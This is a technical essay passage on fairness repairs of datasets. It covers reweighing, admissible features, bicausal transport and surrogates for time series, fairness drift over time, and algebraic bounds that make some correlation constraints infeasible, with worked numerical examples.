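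Balancing is provably enough if the original data meet two conditions. Once A is known, the features that reflect A must be independent of the label and of the features that reflect it. Once the label is known, the features that reflect the label must be independent of A. The simple digits meet both conditions because a digit's shape does not depend on the colour of the strip.

The second condition often fails when the features cause the label, as in hiring. Suppose that half of each sex was qualified at the firm that hired 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and that the firm hired 80% of qualified men, 60% of qualified women, 40% of unqualified men and 20% of unqualified women. Three-quarters of the hired women were then qualified, compared with two-thirds of the hired men. Reweighing gives more weight to hired women, who were mostly qualified, and to rejected men, who mostly were not. The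 next table compares reweighing with independent coupling when qualification is admissible. Each cell gives the figure for men, then for women.

| Data | Share qualified | Qualified people hired | Unqualified people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50%, 50% | 80%, 60% | 40%, 20% |
| Reweighing | 46%, 54% | 73%, 69% | 31%, 27% |
| Independent coupling | 50%, 50% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |

Reweighing equalises the overall hiring rates but makes women look more qualified than men, although qualification did not depend on gender in the original data. It also leaves a gap of about four points between the hiring rates of equally qualified men and women. Independent coupling avoids both problems here because it equalises the rates separately at each level of qualification.

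The new dependence can also interfere with other fairness methods. Schrouff and colleagues added a training penalty that made the model's score independent of A. On the original review data, the penalty helped the model perform equally well however strong the link was. After balancing, a moderate penalty made performance less stable, because genuine information in the text had become linked to A and the penalty removed some of it.

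### A judgement the data cannot settle

All the selective repairs require someone to decide which features are admissible. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, acknowledge that this decision expresses social norms and values and has to come from users.

Researchers classify the same attributes differently. For COMPAS, Capuchin's experiment treated prior convictions and charge severity as admissible, even though race may influence both. Ghahramanpour and Milani treated both as inadmissible and allowed only age. For Adult, they treated age as inadmissible, whereas Capuchin's experiment allowed it. Neither paper uses the data to show that its classification is correct, and no test on the data could. Prior convictions help to predict rearrest, but they may also reflect how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Someone who gives more weight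 to the effect of policing will want to remove a correlation that someone else wants to keep.

Data alone cannot always show which variable causes which. Salimi, Howe and Suciu describe three variables that always have the same value. A coin flip may set the first variable, which sets the second, which sets the third, or the influence may run from third to first. The data are identical either way, but forcing the second variable to 0 can change the third only if the influence runs from first to third. Capuchin and CausalPre reduce the need for causal knowledge by using a list of features instead of a complete causal graph, but someone still has to judge which features belong on the list.

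This objection applies to simpler repairs as well. Enforcing demographic parity treats no feature as admissible, while deleting only the protected column treats every other feature as admissible. An organisation that makes no list is therefore still choosing which features are admissible, and a written list at least gives critics something specific to challenge. When a feature is disputed, the organisation can repair the data both with and without it on the list and publish both results. In the admissions table, treating the department as admissible leaves the rates at 52% and 28%, while treating it as inadmissible brings both to 40% and removes the 24-point gap.

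## Keeping temporal structure intact

Many datasets follow the same people over time. A lender may have ten yearly credit scores for each customer, and a model that predicts default can learn from changes in the score as well as its level. A repair that is correct for each year separately can still make steady histories erratic, or leave the groups with different patterns of change.

### What a repair can disturb

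A trend is a long-run rise or fall, and seasonality is a pattern that repeats at fixed intervals, such as higher electricity use every winter. Period-to-period changes are the differences between consecutive values. Autocorrelation can be computed for one person's series, by comparing each value with that person's own average, or for a population, by pooling everyone's pairs of consecutive values and comparing them with the overall average.

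The same repair affects these statistics differently. In the running example, suppose everyone's credit score fluctuates around a fixed group mean, with a year-to-year autocorrelation of 0.6.

| Statistic | Correlation Remover, α = 1 | Closed-form repair, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, seasonality and yearly changes | Unchanged | 1.15 times as large |
| Autocorrelation within a person's series | Unchanged | Unchanged |
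| Autocorrelation pooled over people | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |

The Correlation Remover shifts all of a person's scores by the same 5 points, so yearly changes and deviations from the person's average stay the same. The closed-form repair also stretches scores around the group mean, so a 10-point rise becomes 11.5 points. The stretch does not change autocorrelation, because autocorrelation does not depend on scale.

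The pooled figure falls because people stay in the same group every year. Before the repair, the covariance between consecutive years is the between-group variance of 25 plus 0.6 × 75 = 45 from within the groups. Dividing the total of 70 by the variance of 100 gives 0.70. Full removal leaves 45/75 = 0.60. If r is the correlation with the group and ρ the autocorrelation within groups, then

pooled autocorrelation = r² + (1 − r²)ρ

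When r is at its target of 0.1, keeping the pooled autocorrelation at 0.70 would require raising the within-person autocorrelation, ρ, from 0.6 to 0.697. So no repair can meet the target and preserve both exactly. It is usually better to preserve the within-person figure, because the pooled figure loses only the part that came from the group difference.

Protecting it separately for every customer would be excessive, though. An estimate from ten yearly scores has a standard error of about 0.25, so a tight limit on each person's figure would mostly preserve noise. A limit on the average within each group makes more sense.

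### Gaps that grow

A constant shift cannot remove a gap that changes over time. Suppose the gap between two groups widens by 1 point a year for ten years, from 5 points to 15. Subtracting the average gap of 10 from the higher-scoring group leaves it 5 points behind at the start and 5 points ahead at the end. With a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between group membership and score rises from −0.25 to 0.25 over the ten years, but is zero when all the years are pooled. Anyone checking the repair therefore has to look at each year separately.

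Subtracting each year's own gap solves this but changes the trends. One group's mean rises by half a point less each year than in the original data, and the other's by half a point more. A user who wants to preserve trends might let the repair alter each group's yearly change by at most 0.2 points. The gap then still widens by at least 0.6 points a year, or 6 points over the decade. The best repair centres this range on zero, so the gap runs from −3 to 3 points and the correlation reaches 0.15 in magnitude in the first and last years. Keeping the correlation within 0.1 every year requires raising the limit to 0.3 points.

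### When the date becomes a proxy

The date can reveal the group if the groups' shares change over time. Suppose a lender's first group made up 30% of applicants in 2015 and 70% in 2025, and both years had the same number of applicants. The average score rose from 45 to 55, with no gap between the groups in either year. Pooling the two years gives the first group a mean of 52 and the second a mean of 48, because most of the first group applied in 2025, when scores were higher. With an overall standard deviation of 10, the correlation between group and score is 0.2.

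The Correlation Remover would subtract 2 points from everyone in the first group and add 2 to everyone in the second. This equalises the pooled means but creates a 4-point gap within each year, so a lender who compares applicants from the same year would disadvantage the first group. Treating the date as an admissible feature avoids this, because the repair then removes only gaps within years, and there are none. But a model trained on both years could still use the date, or any feature that rises over time, to predict the group. If the model ranks people from different years against each other, the pooled gap matters too.

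Reweighting can remove the link between date and group directly. In 2015, applicants from the first group would get a weight of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and applicants from the second would get 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. In 2025, the weights would be swapped.

### What existing repairs do to sequences

Shuffling scores among all customers within each year preserves every year's mean and variance and removes the link between score and group. But each customer ends up with a series of other people's scores, so autocorrelation drops to about zero, and the typical yearly change in the running example rises from 7.7 points to 14.1. Shuffling each customer's own scores across the years is even less useful, because it destroys their order but preserves the customer's average and therefore the link with the group.

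Random repair causes a milder form of this damage. If a new random draw each year determines whether a customer's score is moved, some scores jump by 5 points for no reason. Using one draw per customer for all years prevents these jumps.

Quantile repair, applied separately to each year, keeps everyone's rank within their group in every year. If the groups differ only by a constant gap, the repair shifts scores by a constant amount, which is harmless. It fails when the groups' scores change differently over time. Suppose that both groups have normal scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in every year, but an autocorrelation of 0.9 in the steady group and 0.3 in the volatile one. Quantile repair changes nothing, because the groups' distributions already match in each year. Yet yearly changes have a standard deviation of 4.5 points in the steady group and 11.8 in the volatile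 one, so guessing someone's group from a single change is wrong only about 28% of the time. A lender who reviews every customer whose score falls by more than 10 points in a year would review 1.3% of the steady group and 20% of the volatile one.

Reweighting whole series alters the data least. Each customer gets one weight for all years, so their scores, year-to-year changes and autocorrelation stay exactly the same. The weights can limit the correlation between score and group in each year while keeping the pooled autocorrelation fixed. The autocorrelation constraint is linear if the yearly means and variances are also fixed. However, reweighting makes estimates less precise, and it needs enough people in each group whose histories resemble those of the other group. Weighting each yearly record separately would not keep the series intact. With whole-number weights, for example, it could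 delete a customer's 2019 record and duplicate the one for 2020.

### Bicausal transport

Removing differences in how scores develop over time requires matching whole sequences. Ordinary optimal transport can do this by treating ten years of scores as ten columns, but it may then base someone's repaired 2016 score on their 2020 score. A forecasting model trained on such data could learn from information that nobody had in 2016. Such a repair also could not be applied to current customers, because their future scores are unknown.

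Bicausal transport rules this out. Let U and V be the score histories of the two groups. A pairing of U with V is causal if, for every year t,

V₁, …, V_t is independent of U_{t+1}, …, U_T, given U₁, …, U_t

In other words, the values paired with a person's history so far may depend on that history and on chance, but not on the person's future. The pairing is bicausal if the same holds with U and V exchanged. The adapted Wasserstein distance is the smallest distance that any bicausal pairing can achieve:

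AW²(U, V) = min E[Σ (U_t − V_t)²], over all bicausal pairings

*Bicausal optimal transport for SDEs with irregular coefficients* (2024) motivates the adapted Wasserstein distance by a drawback of the ordinary one, which ignores what information is available at each time. Suppose everyone in one group scores 50 this year and moves to 40 or 60 next year with equal probability. In the other group, half the people score 49.9 and always fall to 40, and half score 50.1 and always rise to 60. The ordinary squared distance is only 0.01, since every history in one group has a nearly identical one in the other. The adapted squared distance is about 200, because this year's score predicts next year's only in the second group.

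Acciaio, Kršek and Pammer (2024), in *Multicausal transport*, extend the approach to several processes and prove that one can find the best pairing by working backwards:

1. For every pair of histories up to the second-to-last year, find the cheapest way to match the possible final scores.
2. Go back one year and match the possible scores there, counting the expected cost of everything that follows.
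3. Repeat until the first year.

With scores in ten bands, there are ten billion possible ten-year histories, so practical versions need a simple model of how scores develop.

*Adapted Wasserstein Barycenters of Gaussian Processes* (Gunasingam, Mattesini and colleagues, 2026) works out the common target, or barycentre, for normally distributed series. It describes each series by how strongly each period's random shock affects every later value. One case is the AR(1) process, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a new shock. If no group's multiple is negative, the barycentre is the weighted average of the groups' processes when the same shocks drive all of them.

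A repair could use this result by first moving a customer's first score to the value with the same rank in the common distribution. For each later year, it would predict the score from the customer's original history and measure how many standard deviations the actual score was above or below that prediction. It would then set the repaired score the same number of standard deviations above or below the prediction for the repaired series. Johndrow and Lum call this sequential repair conditional chaining, here applied in order of time. Whole histories would then have the same distribution in both groups.

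In the running example, where the groups differ only in their means, this gives the same constant shift as before. For the steady and volatile groups, the autocorrelation between the first two years changes from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.65 for both, and the standard deviation in the second year falls from 10 to 9.2. Neither group keeps its own pattern, because the pattern could be used to identify the group.

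Autocorrelation can even disappear entirely, as it does in the barycentre when Gunasingam and colleagues combine two processes with multiples of 0.5 and −0.5 over two periods. In a simulation with ten processes over 30 periods, half with positive multiples and half with matching negative ones, the correlation vanished between values an odd number of periods apart but remained between values an even number apart. They also show that the barycentre of AR(1) processes is generally not an AR(1) process, so an AR(1) model fitted to each group before the repair might no longer suit the repaired data.

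Bicausal transport has entered fairness research only recently, and for a different purpose. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), who knew of no earlier use in the field, apply it in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* to a two-step "sequence" in which an admissible feature, such as income, is followed by a model's output. They heavily penalize pairing people with different incomes, so the distance compares men's and women's outputs at each income level. Adding this distance to the training loss generally gave better trade-offs between fairness and performance than competing methods. The experiments did not involve data repair or time series.

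### Surrogate series

Time-series analysts have long had a way to rearrange data while preserving chosen statistics. They use it to create surrogates, artificial series that share certain properties with a real one but are otherwise random, and then test whether those properties explain everything in the real series. Schreiber (1998), in *Constrained randomization of time series data*, proposed a general method:

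1. Write a cost function that is zero when the series meets every constraint, for instance the largest deviation from the original autocorrelations.
2. Swap two randomly chosen values.
3. Accept the swap if it lowers the cost. If it raises the cost by ΔE, accept it anyway with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where the "temperature" T controls how often the search tolerates a step in the wrong direction.
4. Lower T gradually and repeat.

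This search is called simulated annealing. Because it only swaps values, the distribution stays exactly the same. Schreiber compared it with a plain shuffle and two faster methods on series of 1,000 values, with computing times from a 1990s workstation:

| Method | Remaining error in autocovariance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle | 0.82 | Negligible |
| Adjusted Fourier transform | 0.08 | 0.01 seconds |
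| Iterative Fourier method | 0.03 | 2 seconds |
| Annealing, fast cooling | 0.0055 | 2 minutes |
| Annealing, slow cooling | 0.0003 | 10 hours |

The cost function can include almost any property of the data. In one example, Schreiber rearranged a sleeper's heart rate readings while preserving both their autocorrelation and their correlation with the sleeper's breathing at delays of up to 500 steps. In another, the surrogate preserved how the series' variance changed over time. According to *Surrogate time series*, a review of these methods, genetic algorithms should also be able to do the search.

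Adapting this to dataset repair would take two changes. First, the swaps would have to exchange scores between people in the same year, because swapping values within one person's series leaves the person's average unchanged and so cannot weaken the link with a fixed attribute such as race. Second, the cost function would need a term for the distance from the original data, because surrogates are supposed to differ from the original, while a repaired record should still describe the same person. The function could combine that distance with the amount by which each year's correlation exceeds τ and the error in each group's autocorrelation. A penalty does not guarantee that the correlations stay within τ, so the user would have to check the result.

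Nobody appears to have tested surrogate methods or bicausal transport as a repair for real people's histories. The calculations above show what these tools would do under simple assumptions, but their performance on data with missing years, short histories and small groups is unknown.

### Forecasts, loans and insurance

Research on fairness over time has mostly changed models instead of data. Bagattini and Shao (2025), in *Prejudiced Futures*, call bias in time-series forecasting relatively underexplored. Their example is electricity demand, where poorer households may use power differently and appear less often in smart-meter data. A forecast can then underestimate these households' needs, and usage patterns can serve as proxies for income even without a demographic column.

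*Fairness in Forecasting of Observations of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Zhou, Mareček and Shorten, 2022) addresses groups with too little data. Its "subgroup fairness" minimises the average forecast error of the worst-served group. The average is taken over each person's series first and then over people, so people with long histories do not count more than those with short ones. "Instantaneous fairness" minimises the largest error for anyone at any time. Zhou et al. tested both on COMPAS and on simulated data with some of one group's observations randomly deleted. Both criteria aim at equal accuracy, so a forecast that meets them can still depend strongly on A.

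*FairDRL-ST* (2025) comes closer to removing a group signal. It forecasts demand for urban transport with a neural network that learns to separate sensitive information from information useful for the task, and it needs no group labels in training. Fairness improved across several measures, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. But the separation happens inside the network, so the method produces no repaired dataset for others to use.

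Lending raises a further problem because decisions change later data. Someone who is refused a loan may have a lower credit score the following year as a result. Raising that person's earlier score in the records does not undo the refusal or its effects on later scores.

Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, model this feedback explicitly. They train a neural network on past series to simulate how features respond to decisions, then train a decision model on the simulated series. The decision model minimises a weighted sum of its prediction error, its direct discrimination at each step, and the Wasserstein distance between the groups' features at a chosen future date. These aims can conflict. Lending strictly by credit score may not narrow the gap in scores, while favouring the disadvantaged group may count as discrimination against the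 other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the decisions may not be enough to reach long-term parity. They also assume that features always respond to decisions in the same way, and they tested the method only on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

A long-term insurance premium depends on a chain of events, so there is no single outcome to make fair. The price of long-term care cover, for example, depends on the yearly chances of becoming disabled, recovering or dying. In *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026) split the problem into one regression for each type of transition. Each regression predicts the number of transitions from a person's characteristics and the time during which the transition could have happened. Methods designed for ordinary regressions, including repairs of the input data, then apply to each regression. Lim and colleagues demonstrated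 this with data from a US survey of health and retirement by adjusting the predictions. They describe how a data repair would fit in, but they did not test one.

### Repairs that decay

A repaired dataset still describes the past, even if the repair preserves every temporal statistic. The stationarity that Langbridge and colleagues assume for archives often fails. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) classifies these failures by what changes. In a demographic shift, the groups' proportions change. In a covariate shift, the features change but their relationship with the label does not. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, and in a concept shift, a relationship between variables changes.

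A demographic shift can push a correlation over its limit even if nobody's score changes. A gap of 3.3 points between the groups gives a correlation of 0.1 when the smaller group is a tenth of the population, but 0.17 if that group grows to half.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* examined models that predicted deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery, using 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. The researchers checked the models, which were trained on data from 2013, every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Gaps in performance by race and sex changed over time. Updating the models on the whole population closed some of these gaps but widened others, so regular retraining alone does not maintain fairness.

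*ABCinML* (Almuzaini, Pennock and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on how well a data repair holds up over time. It compares reweighing the data once, reweighing and retraining in every period, and a third method that forecasts the next period's mix of groups and labels from recent averages and blends the weights for that forecast with the current ones. Most fairness benchmarks have no timestamps, so the paper uses three datasets that do: donations to school projects (with school poverty as the protected attribute), toxic online comments (gender), and Californian census records from 2014 to 2018 (race). The table shows the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

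| Approach | School projects: average | Worst month | Comments: average | Worst month | Census: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.309 | 0.430 | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.107 |
| Reweighing once | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.079 |
| Reweighing every period | 0.071 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.074 |
| Reweighing with forecasts | 0.064 | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.058 |

Repeating the repair more than halved the average gap for school projects and comments, compared with repairing once. Part of this reduction may come from retraining on more data, which also made the models more accurate. The census gap barely changed, but that dataset covers only five years.

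The advantage of forecasting is less certain, because Almuzaini and colleagues report the blend of current and forecast weights that gave the smallest gap. Besides the current weights alone, they tried ten blends. All ten reduced the gap for comments, but only two did so for school projects and two for the census data. A developer who has to choose the blend in advance could easily do worse than with ordinary reweighing.

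For school projects, reweighing every month gave a smaller average gap than reweighing once, but a larger gap in the worst month (0.349 compared with 0.261). A smaller average gap doesn't help people who apply in that month, so an organisation that repeats its repair still has to check the gap in every period.

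## When no repair can meet the target

A limit on the correlation between X and A is easy to meet on its own, for instance by shuffling X's values, but the shuffled values no longer describe the people in the data. Users therefore add constraints that tie the repaired data to the original records. Some combinations of constraints are infeasible, meaning no dataset can satisfy them all. Users can often find such a conflict with a little algebra before running a solver.

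### Preserved correlations

Suppose the repair must keep the correlation between X and another feature Z at a. The repair leaves Z unchanged, and Z has a correlation of b with A. Then corr(X′, A) must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

To prove this, rescale all three columns to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and regress X′ and A on Z:

X′ = aZ + √(1 − a²) · U
A = bZ + √(1 − b²) · V

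U and V are the parts of X′ and A that are uncorrelated with Z, also rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over all records gives

corr(X′, A) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · corr(U, V)

The last correlation lies between −1 and 1, which gives the range. A repair that sets U to −V reaches the lower end, so the bound is exact as long as X′ can take any value. The essay *when is correlation transitive* gives the same proof, and *Automatic Classifiers as Scientific Instruments* (2018) traces the result to papers from 1970 and 1975.

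With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the correlation between X′ and A cannot fall below 0.54 − 0.35, or about 0.19, so no repair can meet a target of 0.1. With b = 0.5, it can fall to 0.07. The table shows the lowest possible correlation for other values.

| Correlation of Z with A | X keeps 0.8 with Z | X keeps 0.9 with Z | X keeps 0.95 with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
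| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

For positive a and b, full removal is possible only if a² + b² is at most 1.

A repair that only just satisfies the bound can reveal more about the group than the original data did. Suppose the credit score and income each have a correlation of 0.5 with the group and 0.9 with each other. Together they explain 26% of the variance of A in a linear regression. Reducing the score's correlation with the group to 0.1 while keeping its correlation with income at 0.9 is feasible, but the two columns then explain 89%. The repaired score has to offset the group signal in income, so a model given both columns can infer each person's group. At the exact limit, X′ depends only on Z and A and retains nothing else from the original X.

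Statisticians usually encounter this bound when two variables come from different surveys and nobody has recorded both for the same people. *Sensitivity Analysis for Inference with Partially Identifiable Covariance Matrices* (2013) derives it for that situation. The National Academies give an example in which two correlations are known to be 0.8, so the third can be anywhere between 0.28 and 1.

### Several preserved features

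Constraints that are harmless one at a time can conflict when combined. Let **a** list the correlations that X must keep with several features, let **b** list the correlations of those features with A, and let R be the table of correlations among the features. The same proof, with a regression on all the features at once, gives the range

**a**ᵀR⁻¹**b** ± √((1 − **a**ᵀR⁻¹**a**)(1 − **b**ᵀR⁻¹**b**))

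The terms **a**ᵀR⁻¹**a** and **b**ᵀR⁻¹**b** are the shares of the variance of X′ and A that the features explain. If the features are uncorrelated, each term is a sum of squared correlations. Suppose X must keep a correlation of 0.6 with each of two uncorrelated features, and each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with A. Either constraint alone would allow a repair to remove all correlation between X′ and A, but together they keep it from falling below 0.6 − 0.37, or about 0.23.

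A table of correlations is valid only if no weighted sum of the dataset's columns has a negative variance, a property called positive semidefiniteness. Numpacharoen and Atsawarungruangkit (2012), in *Generating Correlation Matrices Based on the Boundaries of Their Coefficients*, filled a million tables with random numbers between −1 and 1. With three variables, 62% of the tables were valid, but the share fell to 18% with four, 2% with five and 0.001% with seven. A repair is much more likely to produce a valid table because it starts from one and changes only some of the entries, but the figures suggest that nobody should choose a long list of target correlations by hand.

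*Graph-Based Correlation Matrix Generation* (2026) studies tables in which certain pairs of columns must have zero correlation, as in a full repair. It shows that also requiring a minimum average correlation can make such a table impossible. For example, if a table has three columns and one pair has zero correlation, the other two correlations can average at most 0.71.

*Modelling Correlation Matrices in Multivariate Dyadic Data* (2022) proves that when all correlations but one are fixed, the possible values of the remaining one form a single interval. The R function *rho.bounds* estimates the two ends of this interval from data (R Documentation). If each preserved correlation may vary within a range, a script by Skaf (2005) can find the lowest and highest possible values of one correlation. The script, based on an example from the textbook *Convex Optimization*, solves two semidefinite programmes,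 which are convex problems that require the correlation table to be valid.

### The label as the preserved variable

The bound also applies when X must keep its correlation with the label Y. This rarely causes a conflict for a single column. If the credit score has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment, and repayment has a correlation of 0.3 with the group, then a² + b² is only 0.25. A repair can therefore remove all of the score's correlation with the group and keep its correlation of 0.4 with repayment.

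The limit is tighter for all the columns together. Suppose a repair keeps every feature's correlation with Y and with the other features, so that a linear regression on the features still explains the same share of the variance of Y. If no feature correlates with A any longer, the regression's predictions don't either, whereas a perfect prediction would equal Y and have correlation b with A. The explained share plus b² can then be at most 1. In Adult, income has a correlation of about 0.22 with sex, so the features could explain up to 95% of the variance of income. If the correlation were 0.5, the maximum would be 75%.

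### Limits on how far values may move

A cap on individual changes also limits how much the gap between groups can shrink. If no value may change by more than m, one group's mean can fall by at most m and the other's can rise by at most m, so

new gap ≥ |μ₁ − μ₀| − 2m

In the running example, a cap of 2 points keeps the gap from falling below 6. With a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3.

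In practice, the correlation cannot get that low. A gap of exactly 6 requires everyone in the higher-scoring group to lose 2 points and everyone in the other group to gain 2. These changes use up everyone's allowance and reduce the standard deviation to 9.17, so the correlation is 0.33. A lender with a cutoff of 50 would approve 64% of the higher-scoring group and 36% of the other, a disparate impact ratio of 0.57.

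Keeping the standard deviation at 10 means moving some people in the opposite direction to spread the scores out. If scores are normally distributed within each group, the best solution raises roughly the top tenth of the higher-scoring group by 2 points and lowers the rest by 2. In the other group, it lowers roughly the bottom tenth by 2 points and raises the rest by 2. This leaves a gap of 6.8 points and a correlation of 0.34. A limit on changes to yearly trends restricts a repair in the same way when the gap grows over time.

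### Yes-or-no columns and whole people

The correlation bound assumes that X′ can take any value, but the true limit can be much stricter for binary columns. Suppose X, Z and A are all binary and each splits the data in half. Any two of them then differ for a fraction (1 − correlation)/2 of people. If the correlation is 0.9 between X and Z and 0.6 between Z and A, then X and Z differ for 5% of people, and Z and A differ for 20%. Wherever X differs from A, Z must differ from one of them, so X and A can differ for at most 25% of people. Their correlation is therefore at least 0.5, compared with 0.19 for a column with unrestricted values.

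Changing how common a "yes" is can also make it impossible to keep a correlation. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) gives the range of possible correlations between two binary variables. If their rates are p and q, the maximum is

(min(p, q) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population. Half of the minority has a "yes" in column X, compared with a sixth of everyone else, so the overall rate is 20%. Within the minority, X has a correlation of 0.8 with another column, Z, in which half of the minority also has a "yes". If the repair lowers the minority's rate in X to 20%, that correlation can be at most 0.5.

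Numerical columns with a fixed range have similar limits. For example, if two columns run from 0 to 1 and have means of 0.1 and 0.5, their covariance cannot exceed 0.05, because the product of the two values in a row is never larger than the first value. *Sharp Lower and Upper Bounds for the Covariance of Bounded Random Variables* (2021) derives the exact limits for known means, known variances or both.

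Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Linear Dependence between Two Bernoulli Random Variables* explains that finding a joint distribution of discrete variables with a given correlation means solving a system of linear equations, which may have no solution. Datasets add the restriction that the number of people hired must be a whole number. A group of three people can have a hiring rate of 33% or 67%, but not 50%. In a dataset with 101 men and 100 women, the two rates can be equal only if everyone is hired or nobody is. A threshold that allows a slight difference between the rates solves this problem in large groups, but not in very small ones.

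### Groups that do not overlap and empty cells

Reweighting fails if the groups have no values in common. In the earlier example, one group has scores between 60 and 70, and an equally large group has scores between 30 and 40. No choice of weights can bring the group means closer than 20 points. If the weights keep the groups equal in size, the correlation between score and group cannot fall below 0.94. Quantile repair can still give both groups the same distribution, but only by moving everyone 15 points, to values between 45 and 55 that nobody originally had.

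Empty cells, which are combinations of group and label with no records, cause a similar failure. If a firm never hired a woman, no weights can produce a positive hiring rate for women. The only way to equalise the rates is to give every hired man a weight of zero.

A repair is possible when a cell is nearly empty, but it relies on very few records. Suppose a firm hired 50 of 100 men and one of 100 women. A model then learns almost everything about hired women from one person, and reweighing gives her a weight of 25.5. With these weights, an average over the 100 women is about as precise as an unweighted average over 14.

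### Several protected attributes

A repair may be unable to remove a variable's correlations with two protected attributes at once, even if it could remove either one alone. Suppose X must keep a correlation of 0.85 with Z, and Z has a correlation of 0.5 with both sex and race, which are independent of each other. Z's squared correlations with variables that are uncorrelated with each other can sum to at most 1. A repair could therefore make X uncorrelated with either attribute, since 0.85² + 0.5² is 0.97, but not with both, since 0.85² + 0.5² + 0.5² is 1.22. At least one of X's correlations with sex and race must be 0.16 or more.

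Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations a repair must cover. Two sexes, five racial categories, three age bands and a binary label make 60 combinations, and reweighting needs records in nearly all of them. Scarone and colleagues note that most earlier work considered one attribute with two groups and one outcome with two values, so it offers little evidence of how often reweighting across several attributes is feasible.

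### Parity in binned data

Organisations often bin a dataset before they share it, replacing exact values with ranges such as income bands. In *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026) look for bins in which every group has the same share as in the whole dataset. Knowing a person's bin then gives no information about their group, and every recorded value is still true, but less precise.

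To find the possible boundaries, the method sorts everyone by the feature and calculates each group's share among the first person, the first two, the first three and so on. A boundary is possible only where these shares equal the overall shares. Each bin must have the overall shares, so the bins before any boundary must also have them when combined. Dividing the data into k bins requires at least k possible boundaries, including the end of the data, which always counts as one.

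In the paper's example, 16 people belong to two equally large groups, and the count includes equal numbers from each group after the 6th, 8th, 12th, 14th and 16th person. Bins can end only at these points, so four bins are possible, with 6, 2, 4 and 4 people, but six are not. Allowing a group's share in each bin to differ from its overall share by up to 17 percentage points gives more even bins of 5, 3, 4 and 4.

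Asudeh and colleagues tested the method on samples of the German credit data, binning the credit amount and treating sex as the protected attribute. With bins of equal size, the largest deviation from a group's overall share was close to 8 percentage points across sample sizes, and exceeded 10 points with five bins. In about a third of cases, no exactly balanced set of bins existed, and that share rose to nearly 60% with more bins. Even when exact balance was possible, the bins often had very uneven sizes. Allowing a deviation of 3 percentage points made a solution possible in every case, with bins of nearly equal size.

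In COMPAS, exact balance was impossible in up to 20% of cases with two racial groups and in more than 80% with three. A 3-point tolerance again made every case feasible, but with three groups and five bins, the bin sizes differed from equal by about 25% on average.

A small tolerance works only if the groups' distributions are already similar. In the running example, the lower-scoring group is over-represented below every boundary. With two bins, the best boundary is at 50, where that group makes up 72% of the lower bin, 22 percentage points above its overall share. More bins cannot help, because merging neighbouring bins never increases the largest deviation. Any binning of these scores therefore needs a tolerance of at least 22 points, apart from bins so small that they balance by chance. Asudeh and colleagues simulated datasets with group means one standard deviation apart and found that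 only one in 30 had an exactly balanced solution.

They also trained two types of model on German credit data with three binned columns. For logistic regression, halving the bias of the bins raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.94 to 0.99. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, but the F1 score for identifying risky loans fell from 0.25 to 0.18. The original ratio already passed the four-fifths rule, so the test doesn't show whether binning can correct a serious disparity.

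### A hiring audit that left the proxies in place

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) shows how much disparity can remain when some columns are off limits. Barach trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset as a stand-in for hiring software, treating high income as a successful application. The model used sex, race and whether a person was over 40. It also used education, working hours and type of employer, which Barach classed as merit. Its disparate impact ratio was 0.078 for sex and 0.386 for race.

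For each person, Barach replaced the protected attributes with those of the advantaged group and ran the model again. This changed 8% of the decisions, and correcting all of those raised the ratio only to 0.449 for sex and 0.582 for race. On COMPAS, the same procedure raised the ratio for race from 0.645 to 0.703.

The audit corrected decisions rather than the data, but its result still matters for dataset repair. Education and working hours correlate with sex, so a model that scores everyone by the same formula still gives men higher scores on average. A repair that changes only the protected columns and keeps the "merit" columns intact would leave this source of disparity in place. The high cutoff makes the disparity worse, since the model selected only 12.8% of people.

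Much of the improvement also came from rejecting people whom the model had accepted. Only 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejection to acceptance, so about 7.1% changed from acceptance to rejection. These figures imply that men's acceptance rate fell from about 18% to 8%, while women's rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%.

Del Barrio and colleagues came close to parity on Adult, reaching ratios close to 1 by repairing five of its numerical columns. Barach's limit applies only when education, hours and type of employer are left unchanged. Whether those columns should be off limits is again a question of admissibility.

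### How solvers report a conflict

As in reweighting, a solver can usually prove that a convex problem is infeasible by deriving a contradiction. With a 2-point cap in the running example, the first group's new mean is at least 53 and the second group's is at most 47. The gap is therefore at least 6, which contradicts a target of at most 2. The proof also identifies which constraints conflict, in this case the cap and the target. A constraint on the overall mean is not involved.

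The same kind of proof can show that a set of correlations is invalid. Suppose the repaired column X′ must have correlations of 0.9 with Z and 0.1 with A, and Z has a correlation of 0.6 with A. If all columns are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the sum X′ − 1.31Z + 0.69A would have a variance of −0.11. No column of real numbers has a negative variance, so no such X′ exists.

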